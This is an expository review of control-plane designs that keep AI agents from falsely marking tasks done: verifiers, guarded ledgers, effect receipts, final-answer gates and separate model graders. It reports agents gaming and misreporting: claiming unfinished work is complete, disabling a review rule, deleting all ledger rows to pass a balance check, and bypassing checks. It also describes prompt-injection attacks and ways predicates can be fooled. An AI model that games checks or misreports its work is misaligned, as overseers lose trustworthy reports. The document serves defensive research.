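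These charges don't include the service itself or the work of writing predicates and connecting the verifier to the data. That work could easily cost more than the model charges for a company with a few tasks of each kind, but it would be a small part of the total for one with thousands of similar tasks.

With 100 tasks open at once and a reading every three seconds, the verifier used about a third of one processor core and did not slow another user's requests. Reading every second roughly doubled or tripled the processing time. The gate lengthened placement runs with the delay from about one minute to two, because the control plane had to wait or try again.

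Outside monitoring can also save money if the agent would otherwise do the watching. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a service that follows long computing jobs and wakes the agent when they finish. In two test jobs, the agents never had to ask whether the work was done. An agent that checked every five minutes would have made eight calls in one job and 17 in the other. The saving is calculated rather than measured, and a simple script could do the same monitoring.

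### How far the result extends

The gate works only if its predicate is correct, and an operator wrote both predicates by hand. The researchers tried to automate this step by using a fixed prompt to have a model derive the contract from the goal. The model produced the right contract for all 112 goals, 56 for placement and 56 for deletion. But the goals followed two templates, so the test shows only that the model is consistent on familiar requests. A model that misread a new kind of request would write the wrong predicate, and the gate would enforce it.

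The verifier also needs fast, read-only access to the system that holds the true state, and a stable way to identify each task. An operator's own file service can provide both. An airline that relies on an outside payment company may see only that its refund request was accepted, which puts it in much the same position as the agents that mistook an accepted job for a finished transfer.

The study covers two tasks on one service, both with a clear end state and a short deadline, and one kind of fault, which affected only placement. It gives no evidence on jobs with several stages, where one stage might have to meet its contract before the next begins and a failure might require undoing earlier work. It does compare several rules on the same runs, whereas Nguyen and Tran's earlier case study of a gate had no ungated runs for comparison and no real rollbacks.

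Restricting the agents' tools may also have affected the results. The harness blocked 117 calls to tools outside the set allowed for the task, 64 of them to a function that offered another way to place a file. Some agents that appeared to have requested no transfer may have been trying to use this function instead. If so, they failed partly because of the harness, and a different set of tools would have produced fewer failures.

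None of the agents had a reason to cheat, but an agent trained with a reward for passing the gate might look for the easiest way to satisfy the predicate. For placement, an agent that could write files directly might put any 4,096 bytes at the target under the right name, and the file would pass both the gate and the later observations. Comparing the file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with the original's would catch this, but the verifier would then need access to the file's contents as well as its size.

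## Task records that only a passed check can close

A completion gate is no use if the agent can switch it off, as one coding agent did with a review rule, or can write "done" in the task record without passing the check.

To prevent this, a control plane can treat the task record as a state machine, which has a fixed set of statuses and rules for moving between them. Engineers call the condition for a change of status a guard. For example, a guard might let a task move from "open" to "done" only if the verifier has passed the latest version of the work. The software records each verdict and the decision that followed in a ledger, a log that it adds to but never edits.

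A guard also has to test whether the task is done. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026. The harness accepts a completion only if a person has just given input or the claim comes from the agent's current round of work. This stops an agent from closing a task with an outdated claim, but it doesn't test whether the claim is true. DeepSeek's documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration".

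### From an attempt to a final status

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a harness in which the guard depends on a verifier, which they call a gate. Before a run, the task's author writes the instructions and the verifier, sets a maximum number of attempts, and lists the protected files. These include the verifier's code and its reference data. The agent can change only the other files in its workspace. The harness then runs a loop:

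1. The agent works on the task.
2. The harness looks for changes to the protected files. If it finds any, it ends the run before the verifier sees the work.
3. The verifier reads the files, but not the agent's messages. It returns a pass, a rejection or "incapacity", which means that it couldn't judge the work.
4. The harness adds the verdict to the ledger.
5. After a pass, the status becomes DONE. After an incapacity verdict, it becomes ERROR.
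6. After a rejection, the agent tries again. If it has used all its attempts, or has made no progress for a set number of them, the status becomes HALT.

Two more statuses, PAUSE and KILLED, cover runs that are waiting for a person's approval and runs that someone has stopped.

The ledger sits outside the agent's workspace. Each entry includes a hash (a type of checksum) of the previous entry, so editing an old entry leaves a mismatch in the next one. This doesn't protect the last entry, which holds the final verdict, because no entry follows it. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash. To rule this out, an operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

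### Why the agent's claim can't close a task

The steps of the loop prove that every DONE comes from a verifier. The procedure sets DONE in only one place, and the guard there requires a pass. Only the verifier can produce a pass, and it never receives the agent's messages. The harness writes the verdict to the ledger before it reaches that guard, so every DONE has a recorded pass. No guard uses the agent's claim to have finished. A project with several tasks is DONE only if each task is, so its DONE also depends on recorded passes. Anyone with the run's files can confirm this without running the agent again.

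A second proof shows that the process stops. For one task this is simple, because the harness counts the attempts, although each run of the agent and verifier must itself end. Projects are harder, because a failed task can send an earlier task back for repair, and the repeated tasks get a fresh set of attempts. The authors therefore set one limit, R, on the number of repair rounds in the whole project. The total number of attempts can't exceed

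(R + 1) × the sum of the tasks' attempt limits

With three tasks, ten attempts each and two repair rounds, an operator can calculate before starting that there will be at most 90 attempts. The paper warns that if each task had its own repair limit, two tasks could send each other back for repair forever. That could happen only if repairs also reset those limits, because otherwise the limits would run out.

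Neither proof shows that the work is correct. A process can stop without achieving anything. In one case, a missing setting made the agent program return nothing, and the harness reported HALT after four attempts in which the agent did no work. The proof about DONE establishes only where the status came from, so if the verifier accepts bad work, the ledger will contain a genuine pass for it. In a test on a new kind of defect, the repaired verifiers accepted 14 of 60 defective results.

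Even if the verifier never sees the agent's messages, the agent's claim can still reach it through the files. If the predicate only required status.txt to contain the word "complete", the agent could pass by writing that word. The paper calls a check self-attested when the party being judged controls the value the check reads.

### Testing the harness

A proof about a procedure doesn't show that the software follows it, so the paper also reports tests of the stopping rules. In nine cases, a script repaired one faulty record per attempt, with a limit of ten attempts. The loop should need one attempt for each faulty record, up to ten, and with 12 or 16 it should stop after ten attempts and report HALT. All nine results were as expected. In four other cases, the script stopped making progress after zero, one, two or four attempts, and each time the loop halted three attempts later, as designed.

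Perfect agreement can also come from a test that doesn't measure anything. As a positive control, the paper's program reported results only after it had recorded one run finishing and another stalling. Both happened as expected, which makes the agreement more credible, but the tests covered only the harness's counting and involved no AI agent.

The tests also included workers that cheated. One claimed to have finished without changing anything, one edited the verifier, and one added a configuration file that could change which tests ran. None of the three reached DONE. Another worker deleted the file it was supposed to repair, which the harness can stop only if the verifier checks that the file's contents are still there.

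All 16 runs with real agents (four agents on four tasks) reached DONE on the first attempt. The paper interprets this as consistent with the verifier, not the model, deciding the outcome. But the tasks were easy, and the results would probably have been the same if the harness had accepted the agents' own reports.

An accident in an earlier run is more informative. One agent's settings kept it from saving work in the folder that the verifier reads, but it still reported success. The verifier rejected all four attempts on every task, and the runs ended in HALT. A harness that relied on self-reports would have recorded the tasks as done.

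The authors also found places where their software didn't match the proofs. For four releases, it didn't write the hashes that the proof about tampering relied on. The ledger also recorded which verifier had made each decision, but it relied on the verifier to identify itself, so a dishonest verifier could have given a false identity.

### Balancing the books by deleting them

In one of the authors' own tasks, the agent receives a set of accounts that don't balance and has to repair them. The original verifier checked that total debits equalled total credits and that every transaction had a category. An agent could close this task without doing the work, as in this example with invented figures:

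1. The accounts contain 40 transactions, with debits of $9,200 and credits of $9,050.
2. The agent deletes all 40. It has permission to edit this file, and it leaves the protected files alone.
3. The verifier adds up the debits and credits. Both come to $0, so they match. No transaction lacks a category, because there are no transactions. The verifier returns a pass.
4. The harness records the pass and sets the task to DONE after one attempt.
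5. An auditor later examines the ledger. Every hash matches, and there is a genuine pass behind the DONE.

The accounts are gone, but someone who read only this audit trail would have no reason to suspect it. Every entry is true, the verifier ran, and both of its conditions held.

The instructions had told the agent not to delete rows, but the verifier didn't check for this. The authors fixed the task by storing the original transaction identifiers and rejecting the work if any are missing. An agent can no longer pass by deleting rows, but it could still keep every transaction and balance the accounts by changing an amount to the wrong figure. To catch that, the verifier would need to compare the amounts with another record, such as a bank statement.

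### Who writes the condition

Writing a careful verifier for every task takes time, so a company with many different tasks may let its agents write the checks instead. Beeri's *Verification-as-Code* describes how agent.ceo, the company he founded, does this with its own 11 agents. According to his second post with the same title, finished work first gets the status "completed_unverified". The company's server then runs the task's checks, such as requesting a web page or running a test suite, and the task becomes "verified" only if the required checks pass. If a task has acceptance criteria but no checks, the agent has to add checks before it can complete the task.

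In Beeri's example, an agent had to repair a search page that returned a "not found" error. To meet the criteria, the page had to return status 200, the usual code for success, and the existing tests had to pass. The agent wrote one check that searched for "test" and looked for status 200, and another that ran the 43 existing tests. Both checks passed. But a search page that never found anything could also return status 200, and tests written before the repair might not cover that case.

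The server runs the checks, so the agent can't invent their results. But the agent can still choose checks that are too easy, and the rule as described would let it write them after seeing what its work does. Beeri writes in the second post that whoever assigns a task sets the checks and that the agent can't change them. This protects existing checks, but the same post also describes the agent supplying any that are missing. It would be safer to have someone else approve the agent's checks before work starts.

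The company reports that the share of tasks marked "done" that were actually complete rose from about 55% to 94%. These are its own figures for a product it sells, and it doesn't explain how it determined which tasks were complete. Beeri attributes the remaining 6% to incomplete checks and ambiguous criteria. If that is right, every remaining false completion comes from how people or agents wrote the condition.

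Another option is to write one rule for each type of task. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (Xie, Dou and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that writes mathematical proofs for Rocq, a program that checks proofs by compiling the file. In early experiments, the agent reported success when theorems were still unproved or when only a separate test file had compiled.

| Type of task | What closes it | What could still be wrong |
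|---|---|---|
| Proof | The target file compiles, and each requested theorem has a finished proof | The proof may rely on an unproved assumption added elsewhere in the file |
| New file | The file compiles with no unfinished proofs, and a language model judges that it meets the goal | The model may be mistaken |
| Changed file | The same conditions, and the file has changed if an earlier version is available | The model may be mistaken |
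| Compilation | The file compiles | Proofs may be unfinished |
| Analysis | The answer gives a cause, a location and a suggested repair | The diagnosis may be wrong |

The gap in the proof rule is serious because Rocq accepts an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. An agent could add the hard part of a theorem as an axiom, use it to prove the rest, and still satisfy the rule. Xie and colleagues leave the search for such assumptions to a later audit. The system also has to turn the user's request into a list of theorems, and it would not check any theorem it left off.

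Nguyen and Tran instead apply the same 11 conditions to every task. The agent proposes completion, and a verifier decides whether to accept the proposal. Among other conditions, the agent must claim that the task is fully done, the evidence must meet a minimum standard, someone must be responsible for the task, and nobody may have vetoed it. If any condition fails, the task stays open. The verifier can read the work but not change it. Otherwise it would be approving its own changes, and the log wouldn't show which changes it had made.

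General conditions save work, but most of them test whether the records are in order. The agent that did the task can also supply the evidence, so the strictness of the minimum standard matters a great deal. The system's logs contain 1,800 verifications with a known result, and 1,791 of them passed. Nguyen and Tran say that this isn't a success rate for tasks. Only 17 verifications came from production work, and the verifier passed nine and blocked eight. The logs give only a generic reason for the blocks, so they can't show whether the verifier was right.

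### When evidence expires

A passed check applies only to the version checked. In Xie and colleagues' system, any edit to the source file cancels the last compiler result and returns the task to a working state. An agent therefore can't compile the file successfully, edit it again and use the old result to finish the task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues apply a similar rule to tasks that depend on each other. When the harness sends a task back for repair, it also reopens every later task that depends on it, including finished ones. If a report uses figures from a spreadsheet and the agent has to redo the spreadsheet, the report needs a new check even if nobody has edited it. Under Nguyen and Tran's conditions, a task also can't close until the system has refreshed any out-of-date background information the task relied on.

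These rules work only if the control plane detects the change. A website can stop working without any edit to the agent's workspace. For such tasks, the verifier should run immediately before the status changes, or each pass should expire after a set time. DONE still means only that the condition held when the verifier ran, so a booking that has to exist next week may need another check then.

### When the verifier can't decide

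A check can fail because the work is bad or because the verifier is broken. The two can look identical, for example when a program can't read a file. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish them by who was responsible for the file. If the agent was supposed to write it, the verifier rejects the work and the agent tries again. If it is one of the verifier's protected files, the run stops with ERROR, because the agent isn't allowed to repair it.

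Before this rule, 24 of the paper's verifiers reported incapacity when the agent had produced an empty or broken file. That ended the run, even though the agent could have received the error message and fixed the file. The opposite mistake is possible at agent.ceo, where verification produces only a pass or a fail. If the test environment were down, the agent could spend its attempts trying to repair work that was already correct. After three failures, the system sends the task and the error messages to the agent's manager, which limits the waste.

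*FinVerify* (2026) checks claims made by financial agents and accepts them, rejects them or abstains. It abstains if a required check can't finish and no other check has proved a violation. It also abstains if no check applies, so a claim can't pass just because there was nothing to test. Only a deterministic check can prove a violation, so a problem flagged by a language model or other learned check isn't enough to reject a claim.

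Stopping the run is reasonable when a reference file is missing, but too drastic when a check fails because of a brief network fault. In that case, the control plane should wait and rerun the verifier without restarting the agent, as the gate on the live data service did when its readings weren't sufficient. If the verifier stays down, the control plane should leave the task open and tell a person why.

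### Who may overrule the verifier

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness, a person can stop a run or withhold approval, but only a pass from the verifier leads to DONE. If the verifier wrongly rejects finished work, someone has to correct the verifier and rerun it. This keeps the meaning of DONE clear, but it could be a serious problem if the task is urgent and the verifier's author is away.

agent.ceo's two posts disagree on this point. Beeri's second post says that nobody can override the checks. The other lets agents bypass them by giving a reason, such as a change that contains no code to test. The system logs each bypass and flags an agent that uses three in one session. In six months, Beeri found two cases of systematic bypassing, and he blames both on checks that were too strict for the work.

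If the agent can approve its own bypass of a check, it again partly decides whether the task is done, even if the bypass is logged. A person should have to approve the bypass, and the task record should show a separate status, such as "closed by hand", with the person's name and reason. Other software could then accept or reject that status, and the operator could count how often people overruled each check.

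## Receipts for each action and a gate on the final answer

A task often has several obligations, and an agent may meet most of them but report that it met them all. *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books the right flight but doesn't update the schedule or the budget. A verifier that checked only for the booking would mark the task as done.

Partial completion is common even with recent models. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7) on work in simulated banks. The agent's main decision was acceptable in 574 of the 800 attempts at single-request tasks, but in 173 of those 574 (30%) it left required actions unfinished. Three of the 25 tasks account for nearly half of the 173, so the rate depends heavily on the task. An agent may have admitted what it left out, so these attempts did not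 necessarily end in false reports. Among the coding reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, though, about a third of the false or unsupported claims overstated how much of the work was complete.

One remedy is to track each obligation separately and mark the task done only when all are closed. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a control plane that does this.

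### One task through TraceGrant

TraceGrant is mainly a security system, and it sits between the agent and its tools. It is meant to stop prompt injection, an attack in which text in an email or web page redirects the agent. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract. The contract lists the actions the agent may take, the obligations it must meet, where each important argument must come from, and what must be true after each action. A program then checks the contract for gaps and contradictions.

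An effect receipt is a record of what actually ran. After each action, the control plane issues one only if the tool and arguments match what it authorised, the call succeeded, the result meets the contract's condition, and the evidence behind the arguments is still valid. The final-answer gate accepts a claim of completion only if each required obligation has closed or is excused by the contract.

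One of the paper's examples is a calendar task.

1. The user asks for a "Follow-up meeting" on May 19, 2024, at 10:00, or at 16:00 if the first slot is taken.
2. The contract contains an obligation to find out whether 10:00 is free and another to create the meeting. The second can't start until the first has closed.
3. The agent queries the calendar, which shows that 10:00 to 11:00 is taken. An event description in the same result contains planted text telling the agent to send data and delete email.
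4. The control plane accepts the occupied slot as evidence and closes the first obligation. The planted text changes nothing, because the contract allows no email actions.
5. The agent proposes a meeting from 16:00 to 17:00. The control plane checks the time against the evidence and authorises exactly one call with those arguments.
6. The calendar tool runs. Its result matches the authorised call, so the control plane issues a receipt and closes the second obligation.
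7. The agent reports that it has finished, and the gate accepts the report.

If the agent had reported success after step 4, the gate would have blocked the report, because the second obligation was still open. If the calendar tool had returned an error in step 6, there would have been no receipt, and the obligation would have stayed open for another attempt.

### Testing each part by planting faults

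Liao and colleagues tested the receipts and the gate by removing each one in turn and rerunning the same cases. They built 126 cases from 21 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking work. They planted a fault in an action in 63 cases and a premature or partial claim of completion in 24. The other 39 were normal tasks and tasks where the agent had to recover from a legitimate setback.

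The examples in this table apply the planted faults to the calendar task.

| Planted fault | Example | Part that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The action fails | The calendar returns an error | Receipt |
| The arguments change | The tool receives 10:00 instead of 16:00 | Receipt |
| The required result is missing | The call succeeds, but the new event has no title | Receipt |
| The agent completes only part of the task | It reads the calendar but never creates the meeting | Gate |
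| The agent claims success too early | It reports the meeting before creating it | Gate |

With both receipts and the gate, the system detected every faulty action, blocked every incomplete claim and accepted no false completions. Without receipts, the system closed an obligation as soon as the control plane sent the call. It detected none of the faulty actions and accepted 58.2% of false completions. The gate still ran, but it relied on a record that listed failed actions as done. Recovery also fell from 77.8% of the relevant cases to zero, presumably because the record showed nothing left to retry.

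Without the gate, the receipts still exposed every faulty action, but the system blocked no incomplete claims and accepted all the false completions. It had enough information to reject many of them but no rule for using it. The paper doesn't state which cases the 58.2% and the 100% cover, so we can't tell from those figures which part matters more.

These results measure detection, not how often such faults occur. The researchers planted the same kinds of fault that the two parts look for, so a perfect score mainly shows that the software works as designed. The closest the paper comes to a natural rate is from separate runs without planted faults in the actions, where the agent's rate of premature success claims was 9.8% with the full system and 16.3% without receipts. TraceGrant doesn't prevent the agent from making such claims, so the gate is there to block them.

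In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) ran a similar ablation on agents that answer questions from data. The agent must submit a certificate linking each required answer to a receipt, and a program recalculates the answer from the recorded data. Liu removed one required answer from each of 36 test tasks. The complete verifier rejected all 36, but it accepted all 36 when Liu switched off the check that every required answer was present. The remaining answers had valid receipts, so the other checks had nothing to reject. Removing some of the other checks made no difference, because another check caught the same faults.

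### The cost in completed tasks

With TraceGrant, the agent completed 80.7% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 85.3% without it, a loss of between four and five tasks. On a second benchmark, completion fell from 84.0% to 80.5%. But when the tasks contained prompt injections, the agent completed more of them with TraceGrant than without it (77.3% compared with 73.1% on AgentDojo).

The receipts don't seem to have caused the loss, because removing them lowered completion on the ordinary tasks further, to 68.4%. Without receipts, the system can treat a failed action as finished, which gives the agent no reason to try again. The contracts are a more likely cause, because five of the 97 were stricter than the reference contracts people wrote for the same tasks and could have blocked legitimate work. The researchers didn't run the full benchmark with only the gate removed, so its separate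 effect on task completion is unknown.

TraceGrant also took 30 seconds per AgentDojo task instead of 23 and used 37% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Most of the system controls which actions the agent may take, so one that only verified completion might add less time and fewer tokens.

Liu's results suggest that a gate on the final answer need not reduce completion. When runs began with deliberately unfinished work, agents stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs under an existing controller and in none of 66 under Liu's gate. Including runs that began with complete evidence, 97 of 132 ended in a supported answer with the gate and 92 of 132 with the controller. The gate added about one turn and a quarter of a cent per run. The questions were synthetic and a program could recalculate their answers, which made them unusually easy to check.

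### A vendor without a signed agreement

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) applies receipts to a business process in which a company takes on a new vendor. The plan has six obligations, including a data processing agreement (DPA). The agent claims to have met all six, but its DPA claim lacks the evidence the process requires.

Salas ran the case with and without a supervisor, a program that compares each receipt with the definition of done for its obligation. Both versions used the small model Phi-4, started from the same plan, and had the model review the plan against a general checklist.

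| Case | Without the supervisor | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is missing | Closed the task in all three runs | Kept the DPA open and asked for more work in all three runs |
| The agent gets one retry | Closed the task without valid evidence in all three runs | Requested the missing evidence, checked the countersigned agreement and closed the task in all three runs |

The experiment used one small model and two constructed versions of a single case, with three random seeds each. Salas set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the three runs are closer to repeats than to separate tests. The design made the outcome nearly certain, because Salas built the gap in evidence into the case and the version without a supervisor had no step that could reject it.

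The self-review produced a correct plan in every run, but it took place before the work, so it couldn't reveal that evidence would later be missing. The experiment doesn't show whether the same model would have noticed the gap if it had reviewed the evidence afterwards.

Separate receipts can also save work when a requirement changes. In another test of the same process, a new privacy policy changed the evidence needed for the DPA after the agent had finished all six obligations. The system with receipts reopened only the DPA, for a total of three repeated tasks over three runs. The comparison system had no record of which obligations depended on the policy, so to be safe it repeated all six each time, for a total of 18.

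A supervisor can still fail if its rules or software are wrong. In a separate test of Salas's system, a revised answer from the model bypassed the final check, and the system closed two of three deceptive runs. Salas has since fixed this. A rule for deciding whether a set of documents was complete also failed on new examples. It flagged all 23 incomplete sets but also blocked all seven complete ones.

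### What a receipt proves

A receipt is better evidence than the agent's report only if the agent can't write it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a design in which the runtime, the software that carries out the tool calls, writes a receipt for each call and signs it with a secret key that the model doesn't have. If the agent claims to have searched a mailbox, the claim is false if there is no receipt for the search, and a reported count of five emails is wrong if the receipt shows three.

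Basu tested the system on responses with planted errors, and it detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature's formula leaves out the count. The formula does include a hash of the tool's full output, so a verifier that still had the output could recount the results.

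A log the agent can edit is another self-report, and so is a receipt signed with a key the agent can access. Liu notes that even a separate program can produce a false record if it is malicious.

An authentic receipt can also contain weak evidence. For a refund, the evidence can range from the agent's own statement to a later check of the payments table.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
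|---|---|---|
| The agent writes "refund sent" | The agent made the claim | The agent may never have requested a refund |
| The runtime logs a request with the status "accepted" | The payment system received the request | The payment may fail later |
| The payment system returns a completed transaction | The system reported a payment with these details | The report may be wrong, or the bank may reverse the payment |
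| A verifier later finds the refund in the payments table | The refund was on record at that time | The amount or the recipient may be wrong |

A receipt that recorded only a command's exit code would also prove little. Yang and colleagues replayed commands from public agent runs with their input closed, and 41 returned a success code. Of those, 12 had not done their work, and another six had printed a failure that the rest of the command line masked.

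TraceGrant's receipts are stronger because they also check the arguments and the result the tool returns. But they rely on that immediate result, which may not show effects that happen later. Orzechowski and colleagues instead had a verifier outside the agent's session read the state of the service. Liao and colleagues leave delayed effects to future work.

Receipts for reading have the same limit. In the file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the log of tool output could prove that an agent had never opened a file, but not that it had reviewed the files it opened.

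### When every receipt is correct

Liao and colleagues also tested TraceGrant against attackers who knew how it worked. Two of 100 attacks succeeded, and in both the receipts were accurate. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had changed the account number and the amount in the bill file. The contract required the agent to take the recipient from the bill, so the agent paid the attacker and the receipt confirmed the payment.

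In the other attack, a landlord's notice contained a new rent and the attacker's account number. The contract specified where the amount had to come from but had no such rule for the recipient, an optional argument. The agent changed both the amount and the recipient. Reading the payments table afterward would have confirmed the wrong payment. Preventing it would have required checking the account number against bank details from another source, or asking the user.

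The paper's review of its contracts missed this gap. The review compared the 97 contracts with their human-written references and found none that was more permissive. This comparison can't reveal an omission that both versions share, so an operator should also test contracts against attempts to exploit them.

Receipts can also confirm actions that are wrong in combination. In one *Bank-World* task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned payments and charge a fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, agents deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. Most of these customers ended up $344.20 short. If the contract had required only "credits posted" and "fees charged", both obligations would have had valid receipts. To catch the error, the contract would need a condition on the total the customer should receive. Hao and colleagues call this joint condition a coupling.

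Some obligations appear only during the work. If the agent postpones an action, for example, it may then owe someone an explanation and a handoff. A contract written beforehand can't list every such case, but it can state a rule. For each conditional obligation, Hao and colleagues specify which records to examine, when the obligation applies, and what must be true afterwards. An operator could use such a rule to require a reminder for every invoice over 30 days late without knowing in advance which invoices those are. The researchers used these rules to create and grade training tasks, so the rules remain untested in a completion gate.

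### What the user hears about unfinished work

When a gate blocks "done", the user still needs to know which parts are complete. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a separate model call writes the final reply from the accepted completion records and the list of pending operations, even when the work ends unsuccessfully. If the reply has the wrong format, the software replaces it with a summary generated from the same records without a model.

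The format check doesn't test every statement, so a well-formed reply can still misdescribe the records. For tasks where such an error would matter, an operator could show the generated summary every time. The traveller would then see that the flight is booked and that the schedule and budget still need updating.

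## Separate model graders and what they add as models improve

Receipts and predicates work when a program can recognise the result, such as a booking or a signed agreement. A program can't easily tell whether a music editor is pleasant to use, or whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. For these tasks, an operator can use a second language model, called a grader, to inspect the result and decide whether it is good enough. Unlike a transcript judge, a grader can open the file or operate the application. Much of the public detail about graders comes from Anthropic, which first tried to work without one.

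### A list that the worker marks itself

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for building web applications over many sessions. Each session started with no memory of the earlier ones. Late in a project, an agent would sometimes see that much of the application existed and declare the work finished.

To prevent this, the first session expanded the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai chat site, the list had more than 200 entries. Each entry gave steps for testing the feature and had a field called "passes", which started as false. Every later session picked an unfinished feature, built it, tested it and changed the field to true.

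The list made missing features hard to overlook. But the agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed, so each entry was still a self-report. The team told the agent in its prompt that removing or editing the tests was unacceptable, and stored the list in a structured format that the model was less likely to overwrite than ordinary text. An agent with permission to edit the file could still have removed or edited the tests.

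Anthropic found that Claude often marked features as complete without testing them properly. It would run unit tests or send requests to the server but fail to notice that the feature didn't work for a user. Results improved a great deal when the team gave Claude a tool for operating a browser and told it to test as a user would. But the tool couldn't show Claude the browser's own alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

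### An evaluator that uses the application

In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineer's account of adding a separate grader. Rajasekaran (2026) explains that agents grading their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

The new harness has three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator builds the application in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tests each sprint.

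1. The generator proposes what it will build in the sprint and how to verify it.
2. The evaluator reviews the proposal. The two agents exchange files until they agree on what "done" means.
3. The generator writes the code, checks its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser. It also tests the server and the contents of the database.
5. The evaluator scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below its minimum, the sprint fails.
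6. After a failure, the generator receives a detailed description of the faults.

Because the agreement comes before any code, the generator can't adjust the meaning of "done" to fit what it has built. The agreement is much more specific than the planner's specification. In one project, the agreement for the third sprint, which covered a level editor for games, contained 27 criteria. But the two agents negotiate without the user, so if both misread the request, the evaluator will enforce the wrong criteria.

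Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a tool that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. With the full harness, the games were playable, although one level had a wall that the player couldn't jump over.

The full harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026), puts the harness's run at about six hours and $200, which implies that the single agent cost less than $10. Prabaker calls the harness an expensive experiment, not an efficient way to build an application. He also describes a fault that the evaluator found in how the server matched requests to functions. The code had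 passed its unit tests, but the fault could have broken the application in production.

The comparison can't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the harness also had a much larger budget and a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. For $200, an operator could have run the single agent about 20 times and kept the best result, but someone would still have had to do the evaluator's work of playing the games to find it.

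### Excusing the faults it found

The first versions of the evaluator were poor. Rajasekaran saw it find real faults, dismiss them as minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. To improve it, Rajasekaran read its logs, noted any disagreements with its judgments, and changed its instructions. After several rounds, the evaluator was better but still missed bugs in parts of the application that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

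An evaluator therefore isn't strict just because it is separate. Rajasekaran's case for a separate evaluator is that making it sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. This observation comes from building these systems, not from an experiment.

Tuning the evaluator in this way also ties it to one person's judgment, which matters most on questions of taste. In earlier experiments with web page design, Rajasekaran used scored examples to align the evaluator with personal preferences. Its scores generally rose over the five to 15 rounds of each run, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, so a completion rule that always kept the last page would sometimes have kept a worse one.

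The criteria influenced the design of the pages as well as how they were graded, because both agents received them. A phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" pushed the pages toward a similar look.

### What changed with Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator review the application only after the generator had built it. With Opus 4.5, the test projects had been at the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of those tasks reliably by itself, so for them the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead". The evaluator still helped with the parts at the limit of the new model's ability.

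This strongly supports the view that better models need less checking, and is also what the cost rule predicts. In Rajasekaran's account, the need for checking depends on the task as well as the model, so an operator could reasonably run an evaluator on a difficult application and leave it off for a simple form.

The last project in the post was a music production program that runs in a browser. It took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. In its first review, the evaluator praised the design but reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The program also lacked the instrument controls and graphical editors for sound effects that the specification called for. In a second review, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Opus 4.6 had made the button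 look functional, so the fault could be found only by using it.

The final program had a working mixer and timeline, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it. The run cost less than the game maker's run, but the tasks are too different for a comparison to show how much the simpler harness saved.

All of this comes from one engineer's account of a few projects. Rajasekaran tested the harness by removing one component at a time, but reports the lesson about Opus 4.6 as a judgment, without failure rates for builds with and without the evaluator. Rajasekaran also assessed the applications knowing which harness had built each one.

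People at Anthropic don't fully agree on which model made another component, the context reset, unnecessary. Earlier harnesses restarted the agent with an empty context because it tended to rush its work as it neared its context limit. According to Rajasekaran and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, this habit largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, but Prabaker credits Opus 4.6 in a talk. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests that operators should test which parts of a harness they need instead of relying on a model's version number.

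Anthropic has released several stronger models since, and they can probably do more tasks without an evaluator. But people also give stronger models harder work, so some of it is still near the limit of what the models can do. In the robot study, for example, Opus 5 still often claimed success after failing. A check can quickly become less useful for a fixed set of tasks, while its usefulness across everything an operator asks agents to do changes much less.

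An operator can measure how often the evaluator finds faults worth fixing by sampling finished work, as with self-reports. If it finds none in 100 tasks, the true rate is probably below about 3%, so at $10 per review, finding one fault would cost more than $330. That would probably be too much for an internal prototype. The sample won't reveal faults the evaluator can't detect, so a person should inspect some of the work too.

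### Outcomes and its five results

In May 2026, Anthropic released a grader as a public beta feature called Outcomes. It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains how the feature works.

The caller (the person or program that starts the task) provides a description of the work and a rubric, a document listing the criteria. After the agent produces a result, the service starts a grader with its own context window. The grader scores the result against each criterion and sends its explanation to the agent, which can revise the work. The default limit is three rounds, and the caller can raise it to 20.

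| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | The grader finds that the work meets the rubric | The session becomes idle |
| needs_revision | The work doesn't yet meet the rubric | The agent starts another round |
| max_iterations_reached | The rounds have run out | The agent takes one last turn, then the session becomes idle |
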